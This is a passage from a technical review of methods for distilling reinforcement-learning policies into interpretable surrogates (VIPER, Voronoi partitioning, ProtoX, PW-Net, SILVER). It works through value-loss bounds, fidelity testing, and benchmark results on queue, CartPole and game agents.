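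DAgger treats all disagreements alike. Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, show why this can be a mistake if the goal is a good controller. They construct a task of $T$ steps with two candidate surrogates. The first disagrees with the original policy on a share of steps that shrinks in proportion to $1/T$, but earns no reward. The second disagrees on a share that doesn't shrink as $T$ grows, but earns almost the maximum reward. When $T$ is large, choosing the surrogate with the lower disagreement rate therefore means choosing the one that earns no reward.

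Their algorithm, VIPER, follows DAgger's loop but resamples the records before fitting a decision tree. Each state's chance of selection is proportional to

$$V^{\pi}(s) - \min_{a} Q^{\pi}(s,a),$$

which is the loss from taking the worst action there and following the original policy afterwards. States where a mistake is expensive appear in the training data many times, and states where all actions are equally good drop out. In the authors' experiments, VIPER's trees were about ten times smaller than DAgger's. *So, Tell Me About Your Policy* (2025) is a more recent method in the same spirit, which bases its imitation on the advantage of each action, meaning how much better it is than the policy's average behaviour in that state.

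These methods have drawbacks when the aim is to explain the original network. DAgger needs query access, and it queries the network on states it may never visit. A small decision tree has to use some of its few branches on those states, so it may describe the network's usual behaviour less well. A nearest-neighbour surrogate avoids this trade-off because it keeps every record. However, the extra records can supply precedents from situations that never occur in use, and if the analyst standardises the variables, they also affect the surrogate by changing the standard deviations.

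VIPER needs action values, or at least action probabilities, which a black box does not provide. Its weighting also makes it less suitable for showing where the decisions change, because it gives little weight to states where the action values are close. Suppose the queue controller values admitting at 12.0 and rejecting at 11.9 when the line is at its limit, but values admitting at 12.0 and rejecting at 9.0 when the line is short. The state at the limit then gets one thirtieth of the weight of the short-line state, even though it determines where the boundary lies.

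Bewley objects that VIPER fits its tree to the states the tree visits, then uses the tree to prove properties of the black box. This seems to misread the VIPER paper, whose claims of robustness and stability are about the tree as a replacement for the network. The objection would hold against anyone who transferred such a proof to the network.

### From disagreement to lost return

Pokou derives an exact relation between a surrogate's errors and its value gap when the original policy is optimal. Write $V^*$ and $Q^*$ for the optimal values. The local loss in a state is what the surrogate gives up through one action if all later actions are optimal:

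$$\ell(s) = V^*(s) - Q^*(s, \hat{\pi}(s)).$$

It is zero wherever the surrogate picks an optimal action, and positive elsewhere.

Now $Q^*(s,\hat{\pi}(s))$ is an immediate reward plus $\gamma$ times the expected value of $V^*$ in the next state. The surrogate's own value $V^{\hat{\pi}}(s)$ is the same immediate reward plus $\gamma$ times the expected value of $V^{\hat{\pi}}$ in the next state. Subtracting one from the other cancels the reward and leaves

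$$V^*(s) - V^{\hat{\pi}}(s) = \ell(s) + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}\left[V^*(S_1) - V^{\hat{\pi}}(S_1)\right],$$

where $S_1$ is the next state. The expression in brackets is the original difference one step later, so the same equation applies to it, and then again at the step after that. The result is a discounted sum of local losses:

$$V^*(s) - V^{\hat{\pi}}(s) = \mathbb{E}\left[\ell(S_0) + \gamma\,\ell(S_1) + \gamma^2 \ell(S_2) + \cdots\right].$$

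The states $S_0, S_1, S_2, \ldots$ are those the surrogate reaches when it runs the system. Let $\hat{d}$ be the distribution of these states, with a state at step $t$ weighted by $\gamma^t$. Since the weights $1 + \gamma + \gamma^2 + \cdots$ add up to $1/(1-\gamma)$, averaging over starting states gives

$$J(\pi^*) - J(\hat{\pi}) = \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\, \mathbb{E}_{s \sim \hat{d}}\left[\ell(s)\right].$$

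To turn this into a bound, suppose no reward is larger in size than $R_{\max}$. Every value then lies between $-R_{\max}/(1-\gamma)$ and $R_{\max}/(1-\gamma)$, so a local loss is at most $2R_{\max}/(1-\gamma)$. It occurs only where the surrogate disagrees, and therefore

$$J(\pi^*) - J(\hat{\pi}) \le \frac{2R_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\, D_{\hat{d}}.$$

The bound is correct but very loose. With the queue's discount factor of 0.95, the disagreement rate is multiplied by $800R_{\max}$. Returns lie between $-20R_{\max}$ and $20R_{\max}$, so the values of two policies can differ by at most $40R_{\max}$, and the bound is uninformative once the disagreement rate reaches 5%. Even at 0.5%, it allows a loss of $4R_{\max}$, a tenth of the full range.

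It is loose because it charges every error at the highest conceivable price. The action margin gives a more realistic one. It is the difference in value between the best action and the next best:

$$\Delta(s) = Q^*(s,\pi^*(s)) - \max_{a \neq \pi^*(s)} Q^*(s,a).$$

With only two actions, as in the queue, the wrong action is always the next best, so each error costs exactly the margin:

$$J(\pi^*) - J(\hat{\pi}) = \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\, \mathbb{E}_{s \sim \hat{d}}\left[\Delta(s)\, \mathbf{1}\{\hat{\pi}(s) \neq \pi^*(s)\}\right].$$

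If the surrogate disagrees in 5% of its states, but only where the margin is at most $0.1R_{\max}$, the loss is at most $20 \times 0.1R_{\max} \times 0.05 = 0.1R_{\max}$, which is 400 times smaller than the general bound. If action values change smoothly, margins shrink towards zero near a decision boundary, where a reasonable surrogate makes most of its errors. This reduction is less certain with three or more actions, because the surrogate may choose an action far worse than the second-best.

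An analyst cannot read the margin from a black-box policy's actions, but can estimate it with a simulator by forcing each action for one step in a given state, letting the policy continue, and comparing the average returns. When the margin is small, an error reduces the return only slightly but can still mislead the user. For example, a surrogate that misplaces the admission limit by three jobs may lose almost no return, but the user will still have the wrong limit.

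All of Pokou's results compare the surrogate with an optimal policy, but the network being explained is usually not optimal. The algebra still works if the network's $V^{\pi}$ and $Q^{\pi}$ replace the optimal values, and Bastani and colleagues prove a version of this for episodes of fixed length. However, the local term $V^{\pi}(s) - Q^{\pi}(s,\hat{\pi}(s))$ can then be negative, because the surrogate may choose a better action than the network.

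The network described earlier wrongly rejects jobs in an isolated group of states. A surrogate with a large $k$ outvotes these rejections, so it earns more than the network there. These gains can cancel its losses elsewhere, leaving a value gap of zero even when the two policies often disagree. The general bound still limits the size of the gap in either direction, but a small gap does not limit the disagreement rate.

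Exchanging the two policies in the derivation gives the same bound with the disagreement rate on the network's own states. The local terms then depend on the surrogate's action values instead of the network's, so they measure how much return is lost when the surrogate has to continue alone after an error. This loss is much larger if the surrogate cannot recover. A low disagreement rate on the network's states is therefore weaker evidence of a good return than the same rate on the surrogate's states.

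### Testing on fresh states

With $k = 1$, the surrogate reproduces the policy's action on every stored state, so stored states are useless for estimating the disagreement rate. The analyst has to estimate it from a sample of states not used to build the surrogate or to choose $k$ or the distance.

Suppose the analyst draws 3,000 fresh states independently and finds no disagreement. If the true disagreement rate were $p$, the chance of this would be $(1-p)^{3000}$, which falls below 5% once $p$ exceeds about 0.1%. The analyst can therefore state with 95% confidence that the rate is below 0.1%. In general, finding no disagreement in $n$ draws gives a 95% upper limit of about $3/n$. If the analyst instead found disagreement on 30 of the 3,000 states, the estimated rate would be 1%, with a 95% interval from roughly 0.7% to 1.4%.

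If the surrogate disagrees with the network on at most 0.1% of the states the network visits, it averages at most 0.2 disagreements per 200-step episode. It therefore matches the network at every step in at least 80% of episodes, whether or not its errors are independent.

The draws have to be independent, and consecutive states of one episode are not. Fifteen episodes of 200 steps contain 3,000 states, but if the queue stayed short in all fifteen, the surrogate has hardly been tested on long queues. The analyst can either take one randomly chosen step from each of 3,000 episodes or treat each episode as a single draw. In the second case, fifteen episodes without a disagreement show only that fewer than about 18% of episodes contain one.

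The 0.1% limit applies only to the distribution from which the states were sampled. If fewer than one decision in a thousand is made with 20 or more jobs waiting, the surrogate could be wrong in every such state and still meet the limit. To claim anything about long queues, the analyst has to draw a separate sample of states with long queues.

### What distillation benchmarks find

Fitting a simpler model to a trained network is usually called distillation. The largest benchmark, *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs* (Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues, 2025), reports only returns. It covers about 40,000 linear models, decision trees and small neural networks fitted to trained agents. In classic control problems and simulated robots, DAgger produced higher returns than fitting to the original agent's states alone, as the theory of compounding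 errors predicts. The distilled policies almost always matched the original's return in the classic control problems, but on average fell short for the robots and for Atari games.

Benchmarks that report both measures show how loosely they are connected:

| Task | Surrogate | Actions matched | Result when it runs the system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lunar lander (*ReShap*) | Decision tree | 78.0% | 45.6% of the original's return |
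| | Logistic regression | 73.0% | 198.4% of the original's return |
| Antenna control (Terra and colleagues) | Rules with six levels | 80.2% | Return of 10.10 (original 11.08) |
| | Rules with two levels | 70.4% | Return of 10.88 (original 11.08) |

In both tasks, the surrogate that matched fewer of the agent's actions achieved a higher return. *ReShap* concludes that return should be the primary measure and fidelity a secondary one. For an explanation, fidelity should come first, because a surrogate that achieves almost twice the return of a weak lunar-lander agent does not show why that agent lands badly.

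The antenna result is weaker evidence. The differences in return are small, and Terra and colleagues ran few simulations because each took a lot of computation. They also measured fidelity on the same recorded data they had used to build the rules, so the percentages may overstate fidelity on new states.

Liu, Chen and Tan (2023), in *Fidelity-Induced Interpretable Policy Extraction for Reinforcement Learning*, argue that methods such as VIPER prioritise reward over fidelity. Their method adds a penalty to the fitting score when the surrogate differs from the original policy. They tested it in the computer game *StarCraft II* with surrogates that included a nearest-neighbour model. In a small battle with three units on each side, their decision tree matched 89.3% of the original policy's actions, compared with 71.7% for DAgger and 66.0% for VIPER, and it also won more often.

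In a larger battle with eight units on each side, every method had almost the same fidelity, between 76.5% and 79.1%. Win rates ranged from 0.7% for VIPER to 78.8% for a support vector machine, another standard classifier, with the nearest-neighbour surrogate at 64.3%. Each method played 200 test games, so chance cannot explain a spread this wide. The surrogates must have differed in which decisions they got wrong or in what happened afterwards, and the match rate measures neither.

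With continuous actions too, *ORCAID* found that a lower squared error did not always bring a higher return. It suggests that small deviations were especially damaging when balancing a double pendulum. Bewley reports that in the traffic simulator described earlier, the largest decision trees matched over 99.9% of the test actions, but medium-sized trees were about twice as effective at avoiding crashes.

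## Can a few representative states replace thousands of samples?

A nearest-neighbour surrogate with thousands of stored decisions may match its policy closely, but nobody can read them all. An analyst can shrink it by keeping only a few well-chosen states, called prototypes, or by replacing the constant action in each Voronoi cell with a short formula, so that each cell can cover a larger region of the state space.

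Two prototypes are enough to reproduce the queue controller from the first illustration, which admitted a job whenever the queue length $q$ plus 0.7 times the arrival regime $\lambda$ was at most 24. Suppose the surrogate stores only an admission at (11, 8) and a rejection at (21, 15), and copies the action of whichever is closer. The line halfway between them is $10q + 7\lambda = 240.5$. The controller admits when $10q + 7\lambda$ is at most 240. Because this sum is always a whole number, the surrogate matches the controller in all 651 states.

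But the prototypes have to be in exactly the right places. If the surrogate stored (12, 8) instead of (11, 8), it would get 13 states wrong (counting ties as rejections), even though (12, 8) is just as typical an admission. A curved boundary also needs more prototypes, because each straight stretch of the surrogate's boundary lies between a different pair of them.

Formulas help when actions are numbers that change gradually. Suppose a policy sets a heater to $x^2$, where $x$ is a sensor reading between 0 and 1, and the surrogate has to stay within 0.005 of that setting. The surrogate needs 100 cells if each cell has a constant setting, but only five if each has a straight-line formula.

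### Voronoi State Partitioning

Deproost and colleagues combine the two remedies in Voronoi State Partitioning. Their surrogate stores a short list of states, called codewords, each with its own linear formula. For a new state, it finds the nearest codeword and applies that codeword's formula. With two state variables $x$ and $y$, the action is $w_1 x + w_2 y + b$. The weights $w_1$ and $w_2$ show how strongly the action responds to each variable within the codeword's cell, the region of states nearest to it.

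The lookup uses a k-d tree, a data structure that repeatedly divides the codewords into two groups by the value of one variable. A search can skip any branch that is too far away to contain the nearest codeword, so the average search time grows only with the logarithm of the number of codewords. The tree saves little time with a few dozen codewords, since a program could quickly check them all.

The algorithm builds the cells as follows:

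1. Start with a single cell, whose codeword is the first state of the first episode.
2. Run the original policy for an episode and assign each state and action to the cell with the nearest codeword.
3. Fit each cell's formula to the cell's own records by reducing the mean squared error.
4. At regular intervals, split cells where the formula fits badly and merge neighbouring cells with similar formulas.
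5. Towards the end, stop changing the cells and only refine the formulas.

To find where to split, the algorithm goes through the latest episode in order. Whenever the episode enters a cell, the algorithm starts a running average of the squared difference between the formula's action and the policy's. If this average passes a threshold at a state far enough from the codeword, that state becomes a new codeword with its own formula. A codeword therefore marks where an earlier formula became too inaccurate, which is not necessarily a typical situation.

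To merge cells, the algorithm compares the coefficients of neighbouring cells' formulas and deletes one of the cells if the largest difference is below a second threshold. In the first of the two test tasks, this threshold was a generous 0.5. The two state variables there lie between 0 and 1, so two formulas whose three coefficients each differ by slightly less than 0.5 can give outputs almost 1.5 apart. The threshold for splitting corresponded to a typical error of only 0.01. A later split can undo a bad merger, but only before the cells are fixed.

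That task, SimpleGoal, takes place on a square with a goal in one corner and a pitfall in the middle. The agent chooses how far to move in each direction, earns reward for getting closer to the goal, and loses 10 points if it enters the pitfall, which also ends the episode. The best surrogate had 13 cells. Around the codeword (0.891, 0.628), to the right of the pitfall and slightly above its centre, its formulas are

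$$a_x = -0.148x - 0.021y - 0.055, \qquad a_y = -0.420x + 0.231y - 1.095.$$

At the codeword, they give −0.20 and −1.32. Since actions cannot go below −1, the agent moves almost straight down, past the pitfall. A user can work this out by hand, but the full surrogate has 104 numbers, including the codewords' coordinates.

Deproost and colleagues distilled the same network 85 times and tested each surrogate in 1,000 episodes. The surrogates averaged a return of 12.7, compared with 16.6 for the network. The medians were closer, at 15.4 and 17.0, because much of the loss came from the roughly 13% of surrogate episodes that were outliers, with an average return of −8.0. The researchers saw the surrogate sometimes fail to avoid the pitfall, and suggested using more cells or more complex formulas there.

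The paper's claim that surrogates can slightly outperform the network comes from the second task, mountain car, in which an underpowered car has to reverse up one slope to gain enough speed to climb the other. Forty surrogates averaged a return of 93.53, against 93.48 for the network. The paper also claims a higher median for the surrogates, but its table lists the same median for both.

The maps of the two policies differ more than you would expect from these returns. The best mountain-car surrogate, with 32 cells, pushes the car backwards in a much smaller part of the state space than the network does, so it misdescribes the network in some states. The paper reports only returns, so it is unclear how often this happens in use.

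The distance measure may also have affected the shape of the cells. The method adds up the differences in each variable. In the units of the published codewords, position ranges over 1.8 and velocity over only 0.14, so without rescaling, a state's cell depends mostly on position.

### Placing cells with the critic

Voronoi State Partitioning treats errors of the same size alike, even next to the pitfall, where they can be disastrous. *Critic-Driven Voronoi-Quantization for Distilling Deep RL Policies to Explainable Models* (Deproost, Steckelmacher and Nowé, 2026) therefore uses the critic, a second network from the original agent's training that estimates the action value $Q^{\pi}(s,a)$. A black-box policy does not come with its critic, so this method requires more access than Voronoi State Partitioning.

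The new version works from a fixed set of 100 recorded episodes. After fitting the formulas, it selects the states in each cell that lie beyond a minimum distance from the codeword. The critic then estimates the value of the action the formula would take in each of these states, $Q^{\pi}(s,\hat{\pi}(s))$. The algorithm keeps the lowest-valued 50% to 80% of them, depending on the task, and clusters them. The cluster centres become new codewords.

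A standard method, k-means, finds the clusters once their number is set. To choose the number, the algorithm tries several and compares their silhouette scores. For one state, the score is

$$\frac{b-a}{\max(a,b)},$$

where $a$ is the average distance to the other states in its cluster and $b$ the average distance to those in the nearest other cluster. If $a = 1$ and $b = 4$, the score is 0.75, which indicates a well-separated cluster. Cluster centres are averages, so unlike the codewords of the first version, they may be states that never occurred.

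This ranking can mislead, because a low value can mean either that the formula acts badly or that the situation is bad whatever the agent does. When a walking robot is already falling, every action has a low value, and the algorithm may add cells there even if the existing formula copies the policy perfectly. Ranking states by the loss $Q^{\pi}(s,\pi(s)) - Q^{\pi}(s,\hat{\pi}(s))$ would be better, and the algorithm could calculate this from the data it already has.

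With few cells, the result can be very readable. One mountain-car surrogate has only three, where $x$ is the car's position and $v$ its velocity:

| Cell | Force on the car |
|---|---|
| Left slope, around $x = -0.88$ | $-8.972x + 30.034v - 6.660$ |
| Valley floor, around $x = -0.57$ | $-1.846x + 39.945v - 1.567$ |
| Right slope | $1.000$ |

Under the first formula, at $x = -0.88$, the car accelerates right unless it is moving left faster than about 0.04. Under the second, at $x = -0.57$, it accelerates left when at rest and right when moving right faster than about 0.013. On the right slope, the car always accelerates at full force. Together, the formulas describe the familiar strategy of rocking back to gain speed.

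In SimpleGoal, requiring codewords to be at least 0.6 apart produced three cells that met inside the pitfall. The two upper cells sent the agent anticlockwise around the pitfall, and the lower one sent it clockwise. A minimum distance of 0.3 produced nine cells, and some of their borders followed sudden changes in the original policy's direction, especially near the goal.

Diagrams are much less useful for BipedalWalker, a simulated two-legged robot with 24 state variables. Deproost and colleagues plotted the cells by the robot's horizontal and vertical speed, and found codewords concentrated around horizontal speeds of 0.2 and 0.7. They acknowledge that the other 22 variables make the plot hard to interpret. Two states with the same two speeds can belong to different cells.

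They compared the method with a variant that places new codewords at random. These are averages over 20 runs:

| Task | Original return | Critic-driven: return | Critic-driven: cells | Random: return | Random: cells |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleGoal | 15.2 | 13.5 | 3.6 | 13.4 | 6.4 |
| Mountain car | 93.7 | 90.8 | 5.8 | 91.9 | 14.4 |
| Lunar lander | 161.8 | 154.8 | 55.9 | 160.8 | 152.0 |
| BipedalWalker | 313.0 | 226.0 | 116.7 | 195.1 | 363.8 |

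The critic-driven version used far fewer cells for similar returns in the first three tasks. The critic may not be the reason, since the method also places codewords at cluster centres, which could reduce the number of cells by itself. In BipedalWalker, the critic-driven version lost more than a quarter of the original return. Random placement did even worse with three times as many cells, so adding cells alone is unlikely to close the gap.

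This paper also reports only returns. A BipedalWalker surrogate with a return of 226 clearly behaves differently from a network with a return of 313, but the lunar-lander surrogate could either choose actions close to the network's or land in a different way.

### ProtoX: prototypes for images

Linear formulas make little sense for camera images, where each variable is the brightness of one pixel. ProtoX, by Ragodos and colleagues, explains agents that play video games by comparing the current frame with a few stored ones. In *Super Mario Bros.*, it might explain a jump by showing that the situation resembles an earlier one where Mario faced a pipe.

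ProtoX combines two kinds of similarity. Visual similarity comes from the encoder described earlier, which groups states that are close in time and have the same action. Training also uses two counterexamples, one close in time but with a different action and one from another part of the game. It moves the first away from the group, and the two counterexamples away from each other.

Scenario similarity covers states that look different but call for the same action for a similar reason. A hole and a green pipe look different, for example, but Mario has to jump over both. To capture this, ProtoX freezes the encoder and adds a linear layer that can move such states closer together. A penalty discourages large changes in distance, so that visually similar states stay similar.

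The prototypes start as arbitrary points in the resulting space, with a fixed number for each action. For a state at distance $d_i$ from prototype $i$, the similarity is $e^{-0.05 d_i}$. ProtoX scores each action with a learned weighted sum of these similarities and predicts the action with the highest score. Every prototype can therefore affect the score of every action, and a prototype for jumping can also lower the score for running.

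Training adjusts the weights and moves the prototypes so that the predictions match the agent's actions. Further loss terms keep each state close to a prototype of its own action and far from those of other actions. Every 25 passes through the data, ProtoX replaces each prototype with the nearest recorded state, so that users see real frames. Many prototypes end up on the same frame. For the first *Super Mario Bros.* level, merging the duplicates reduced 350 prototypes to 17. Merging does not change any predictions if the merged prototype takes the duplicates' combined weights.

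Ragodos and colleagues measured fidelity directly, on 10,000 states from each agent's own play. They also trained an ordinary image network without prototypes on the same 30,000 recorded decisions, to see how much the prototypes cost:

| Game | Prototypes | ProtoX: all states | ProtoX: action changes | Ordinary network: all states | Ordinary network: action changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Pong* | 33 | 95% | 84% | 95% | 80% |
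| *Seaquest* | 42 | 96% | 87% | 98% | 99% |
| *Super Mario Bros.* 1-1 | 17 | 93% | 94% | 99% | 97% |
| *Super Mario Bros.* 8-3 | 12 | 95% | 89% | 99% | 99% |

The columns for action changes count only states where the agent acted differently from the step before. This is a harder test, because a model that always repeated the last action could do well overall but would get every one of these states wrong. In *Seaquest*, ProtoX was wrong in about one in eight of these states, while the ordinary network was wrong in one in a hundred. All the figures come from a single training run, so small differences may be due to chance.

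The paper also uses ProtoX to diagnose an agent that never jumps and runs into the first enemy. ProtoX matched the fatal frame to one from the start of the level, and covering parts of that frame showed that the match depended mostly on the sky. The researchers conclude that the agent looks only at the sky. But they tested ProtoX's own measure of similarity, which it learned separately from the agent, so the agent may have ignored the enemy for a different reason.

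Prototypes can also puzzle people who don't know the game. The *Seaquest* agent learned to fire at enemies before they appeared on the screen, so some prototypes show it firing with no enemy in view.

### Prototypes inside the agent's own network

If the analyst has access to the agent's network, the surrogate can reuse its encoder. PW-Net, by Kenny and colleagues, keeps the encoder and replaces the final layer with a comparison between the current state and human-chosen prototypes. In *Understanding Deep RL agent decisions*, Borzillo, Ragno and Capobianco present the later Shared-PW-Net, which learns its prototypes automatically and can use the same prototype for several actions.

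Borzillo and colleagues report both return and fidelity. They also tested two simpler versions of PW-Net with learned prototypes. One replaces its prototypes with real states only at the end of training, and the other does so repeatedly during training.

| Model | Car racing: return | Car racing: squared error | *Pong*: return | *Pong*: actions matched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original agent | 218.4 | | 11.9 | |
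| PW-Net | 218.6 | 0.06 | 10.7 | 88.9% |
| Shared-PW-Net | 219.4 | 0.44 | 13.0 | 88.1% |
| Learned prototypes, replaced at the end | 112.1 | 343.80 | 8.9 | 84.8% |
| Learned prototypes, replaced repeatedly | 112.0 | 2.88 | 10.0 | 81.7% |

The last two models have almost the same return in car racing, although one has about 120 times the squared error of the other. PW-Net and Shared-PW-Net both match the original agent's return there, but PW-Net copies the agent's actions more closely. In *Pong*, Shared-PW-Net scores higher than the agent but chooses a different action in about one decision in eight.

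The choice of prototypes greatly affects the return. Vamshi and Yang used the same architecture with one automatically chosen prototype for each class of action. In BipedalWalker, prototypes at k-means cluster centres gave a return of −105.7, while their own method gave 312.1, close to the original agent's 312.3. Their method learns a representative point for each class, pulling it towards states with the same action and away from states with other actions, then uses the recorded state nearest to that point as the prototype. They did not measure how often the actions matched the original agent's.

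### Training a prototype policy directly

Akrour and colleagues skip the black box and use reinforcement learning to train a policy made of prototypes. Each prototype $s_i$ has an action $a_i$, and the policy's average action in state $s$ is

$$\mu(s) = \frac{\sum_i w_i(s)\, a_i}{1 + \sum_i w_i(s)}, \qquad w_i(s) = c_i\, e^{-\tau \lVert s - s_i \rVert^2}.$$

The number $c_i$ sets the importance of a prototype, and $\tau$ sets how quickly its influence fades with distance. The 1 in the denominator is the weight of a default action of zero. During training, the policy adds random variation to $\mu(s)$ so that it can discover better actions.

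Training alternates between two kinds of update. Gradient descent adjusts the action and importance of each prototype. It cannot choose from a list of recorded states, so a random search selects the prototypes. The search swaps some prototypes for states from recent episodes and favours sets in which each visited state is close to one prototype and far from the others. The algorithm also limits how much the policy can change at each update.

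Akrour and colleagues tested the effect of restricting prototypes to recorded states. Returns were generally higher when they let gradient descent move the prototypes freely and made sure the agent kept exploring. But some of these prototypes showed a robot whose limbs passed through its own body, and the researchers could no longer relate them to how the robot moved. With recorded states, they could break down a hopping robot's gait into pushing off, turning the ankle and landing.

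They give two reasons for training the policy directly instead of copying a network. Errors in copying can compound, and a simple policy may need a completely different strategy, such as crawling where a network would run. The second reason makes sense if the aim is a good controller, but it also means that we can learn little from the result about a network trained for the same task, because a crawling policy cannot explain a network that runs.

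With only ten prototypes, a four-legged robot with 28 state variables walked consistently. Its policy has 378 parameters, compared with 6,544 for the neural network. A two-legged robot, however, did not learn to walk even with 40 prototypes, and the policy only kept it upright.

A policy may also need more prototypes to learn a task than to perform it. The hopping robot relied on only three of its ten prototypes, and a running robot on four. When the researchers started training with so few, the robots never learned to walk.

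### How many prototypes are enough?

In this section, only the results for ProtoX and for Borzillo and colleagues' PW-Net variants measure fidelity. ProtoX's match rates come from one final model per game, so they do not show how fidelity changes as prototypes are added. The studies that vary the number of prototypes measure only return.

Akrour and colleagues trained policies with 5 to 20 prototypes on three simpler tasks and 10 to 40 on four harder ones. Neural networks trained by two standard algorithms, PPO and TRPO, did better on every task than the policies with the fewest prototypes. The policies with the most prototypes beat PPO on five of the seven tasks and TRPO on two.

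More prototypes do not always help. Vamshi and Yang found that returns in BipedalWalker rose with the number of prototypes and then levelled off, but in *Pong* they rose at first and then fell. They suggest that encoding *Pong*'s images adds noise, which accumulates with each prototype, though they did not test this.

An extra prototype can also do harm in a simpler way. The queue surrogate with two stored states was right everywhere, but adding the controller's admission at (17, 10) makes it wrong at (18, 10). The new record is correct, but its cell extends across the boundary to (18, 10), so the surrogate admits there while the controller rejects. Reducing a surrogate to a few states and adding states to it both require checking its fidelity again.

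The number of prototypes is also a poor measure of how readable a surrogate is. The BipedalWalker surrogate has about 117 cells, and each cell has a 25-coefficient formula for each of the four actions. With the codewords, that makes roughly 14,500 numbers. Vamshi and Yang needed only one prototype per class of action for the same task and almost equalled the original return, because they kept the agent's encoder. Most of the computation therefore still takes place in a neural network that the user cannot read.

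## How do boundary-based surrogates work, and how do they compare with nearest neighbours?

A surrogate made of stored states shows only indirectly where the action changes, through the boundaries between its cells. Deproost and colleagues concede that these boundaries may be too complex in their method to give any insight. A boundary-based surrogate describes the change directly. For the first queue controller, it could be the rule "admit while $10q + 7\lambda$ is at most 240", where $q$ is the queue length and $\lambda$ the arrival regime. This rule determines all 651 decisions.

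### Linear scores

The simplest boundary-based surrogate gives each action a score and picks the action with the highest one. Each score is a weighted sum of the state variables:

$$g_a(s) = w_a^{\top} x(s) + b_a, \qquad \hat{\pi}(s) = \arg\max_a g_a(s).$$

Here $x(s)$ is the list of state variables, $w_a$ holds one weight per variable, and $b_a$ is a constant. With two actions, only the difference between the scores matters, so the queue surrogate needs three numbers, two weights and a constant. If admitting scores $240.5 - 10q - 7\lambda$ more than rejecting, the surrogate matches the first controller in every state. One more waiting job then lowers this difference as much as an increase of about 1.4 steps in the arrival regime.

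Two prototypes produced the same line earlier. The squared distance from a state $s$ to a prototype $p_a$ is $\lVert s \rVert^2 - 2p_a^{\top}s + \lVert p_a \rVert^2$, and the first term is the same for every prototype. Choosing the nearest prototype is therefore the same as choosing the highest linear score, with $w_a = 2p_a$ and $b_a = -\lVert p_a \rVert^2$. But the linear surrogate's weights can take any values, so the analyst doesn't have to find two recorded states in exactly the right places.

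To fit the weights, a program turns the scores into probabilities,

$$p_a(s) = \frac{e^{g_a(s)}}{\sum_b e^{g_b(s)}},$$

and minimises the average of $-\log p_{a_i}(s_i)$ over the records, a quantity called the cross-entropy. A record costs 0.11 if the surrogate gave the policy's action a probability of 0.9, and 2.3 if it gave it 0.1.

*ReShap* fits a logistic regression, which uses scores of this kind, to a lunar-lander agent. In one state, the scores for no engine, the left engine, the main engine and the right engine are −1.93, 0.82, 0.50 and 0.62. The corresponding probabilities are 3%, 38%, 28% and 31%, so the surrogate predicts the left engine. These percentages describe the surrogate's fit, and the agent itself may not have been close to choosing another action.

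Giving each action its own score matters. *ReShap* also tried fitting a single line to the action's number and rounding the result. The numbers are arbitrary labels, with 0 for no engine, 1 for the left engine and 2 for the main engine, so a state halfway between "no engine" and "main engine" comes out as "left engine". In the Atari game *RoadRunner*, which has 18 actions, the single-line surrogates earned almost nothing. With a score for each action, the surrogates of two agents earned 90.5% and 107.0% of the original returns.

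A linear surrogate also behaves differently from nearest neighbours far from its records. In the earlier example, with an admission at (5, 3) and rejections at (7, 4) and (6, 5), the nearest-neighbour surrogate rejected a job in regime 7 even though the queue was empty. A linear surrogate that used the widest-margin line between the admission and the rejections, $q + \lambda = 9.5$, would admit that job. If the controller admits whenever $q + \lambda$ is at most 9, this surrogate is right in all 651 states, although it was built from only three of them. If the limit is 8, it is wrong in ten.

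This only works if the policy's boundary is straight. Linear scores make every action region convex, which means that a straight line between two states in a region stays inside that region. The surrogate therefore can't represent an isolated group of rejections inside the admit region, and the user can't tell from its map whether the policy has one.

### Neural scores and margin weights

A neural surrogate replaces each weighted sum with the output of a small network, fitted with the same cross-entropy loss. Its boundaries can curve, and an action can have several separate regions. The networks Pokou fitted have 4,417 parameters for the queue and 4,677 for an inventory problem, which is consistent with two hidden layers of 64 units.

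If there are too many state variables to draw the surrogate's map, the surrogate is just a smaller network that the user still cannot read. It remains somewhat useful because its scores change smoothly, while the black box returns only a label. The user can calculate which small change to the state would reverse the surrogate's decision, then query the policy to check whether its decision also changes.

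Pokou's third method uses the same network but gives more weight to records near the boundary. Each record counts in proportion to

$$\frac{1}{\Delta(s_i) + \eta},$$

where $\Delta(s_i)$ is the action margin and $\eta$ is a small positive number that keeps the weight finite when two actions tie. In the earlier comparison with VIPER, the margin was 0.1 at the queue's limit and 3.0 when the line was short. With $\eta = 0.1$, the state at the limit gets about 15 times the weight of the other, whereas VIPER gives it one thirtieth. Margin weighting therefore suits an analyst who wants to place the boundary accurately.

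However, margins depend on action values, which a black box does not reveal. Pokou could calculate them exactly, but other analysts would need the simulator estimates described earlier, which require many runs when the margin is small. If the return of a single run has a standard deviation of 5, estimating a margin of 0.1 with a standard error of 0.05 takes 20,000 independent runs of each action. Using the same random arrivals for both actions would reduce this number. Estimation errors matter most for the smallest margins because these get the largest weights.

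### Finding boundary states first

Another approach is to find states on the boundary and fit a formula only to those. Li, Siddique and Cao (2025), in *From Explainability to Interpretability*, do this with Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing credit among the members of a team. Here the members are the state variables, and each one's Shapley value is its average contribution to the policy's choice. The method, known as SILVER, works as follows:

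1. Run the policy and calculate the Shapley values of all the variables in each recorded state.
2. Group these lists of values into as many clusters as there are actions.
3. Find points about equally far from two cluster centres, and look up the states they came from.
4. Fit a linear formula to those states.

The formula printed for the third step is missing an absolute value. Without it, the search would favour points far to one side.

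Li and colleagues tested SILVER on CartPole, in which a cart moves left or right to keep a pole upright. For an agent trained with PPO, the boundary is where this expression equals zero:

$$f = -0.193x - 0.523\dot{x} - \theta - \dot{\theta} + 0.0014.$$

The variables are the cart's position $x$ and velocity $\dot{x}$, and the pole's angle $\theta$ and angular velocity $\dot{\theta}$. The cart has to move right to catch a pole that is falling right, so a negative $f$ must mean "push right". Suppose the cart is at rest in the centre and the pole leans right by 0.05 but is already swinging back at 0.1. Then $f$ is about 0.05, so the rule pushes left to slow the swing. A list of precedents would make this logic much less clear.

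A linear surrogate's coefficients can be readable and still be wrong. *ReShap* fitted a linear rule to a PPO agent in CartPole, and that rule weights the angle about 6.5 times as heavily as the angular velocity, while SILVER's rule gives them equal weight. The two rules may describe separately trained agents, and their comparable returns don't show whether either rule matches its own agent.

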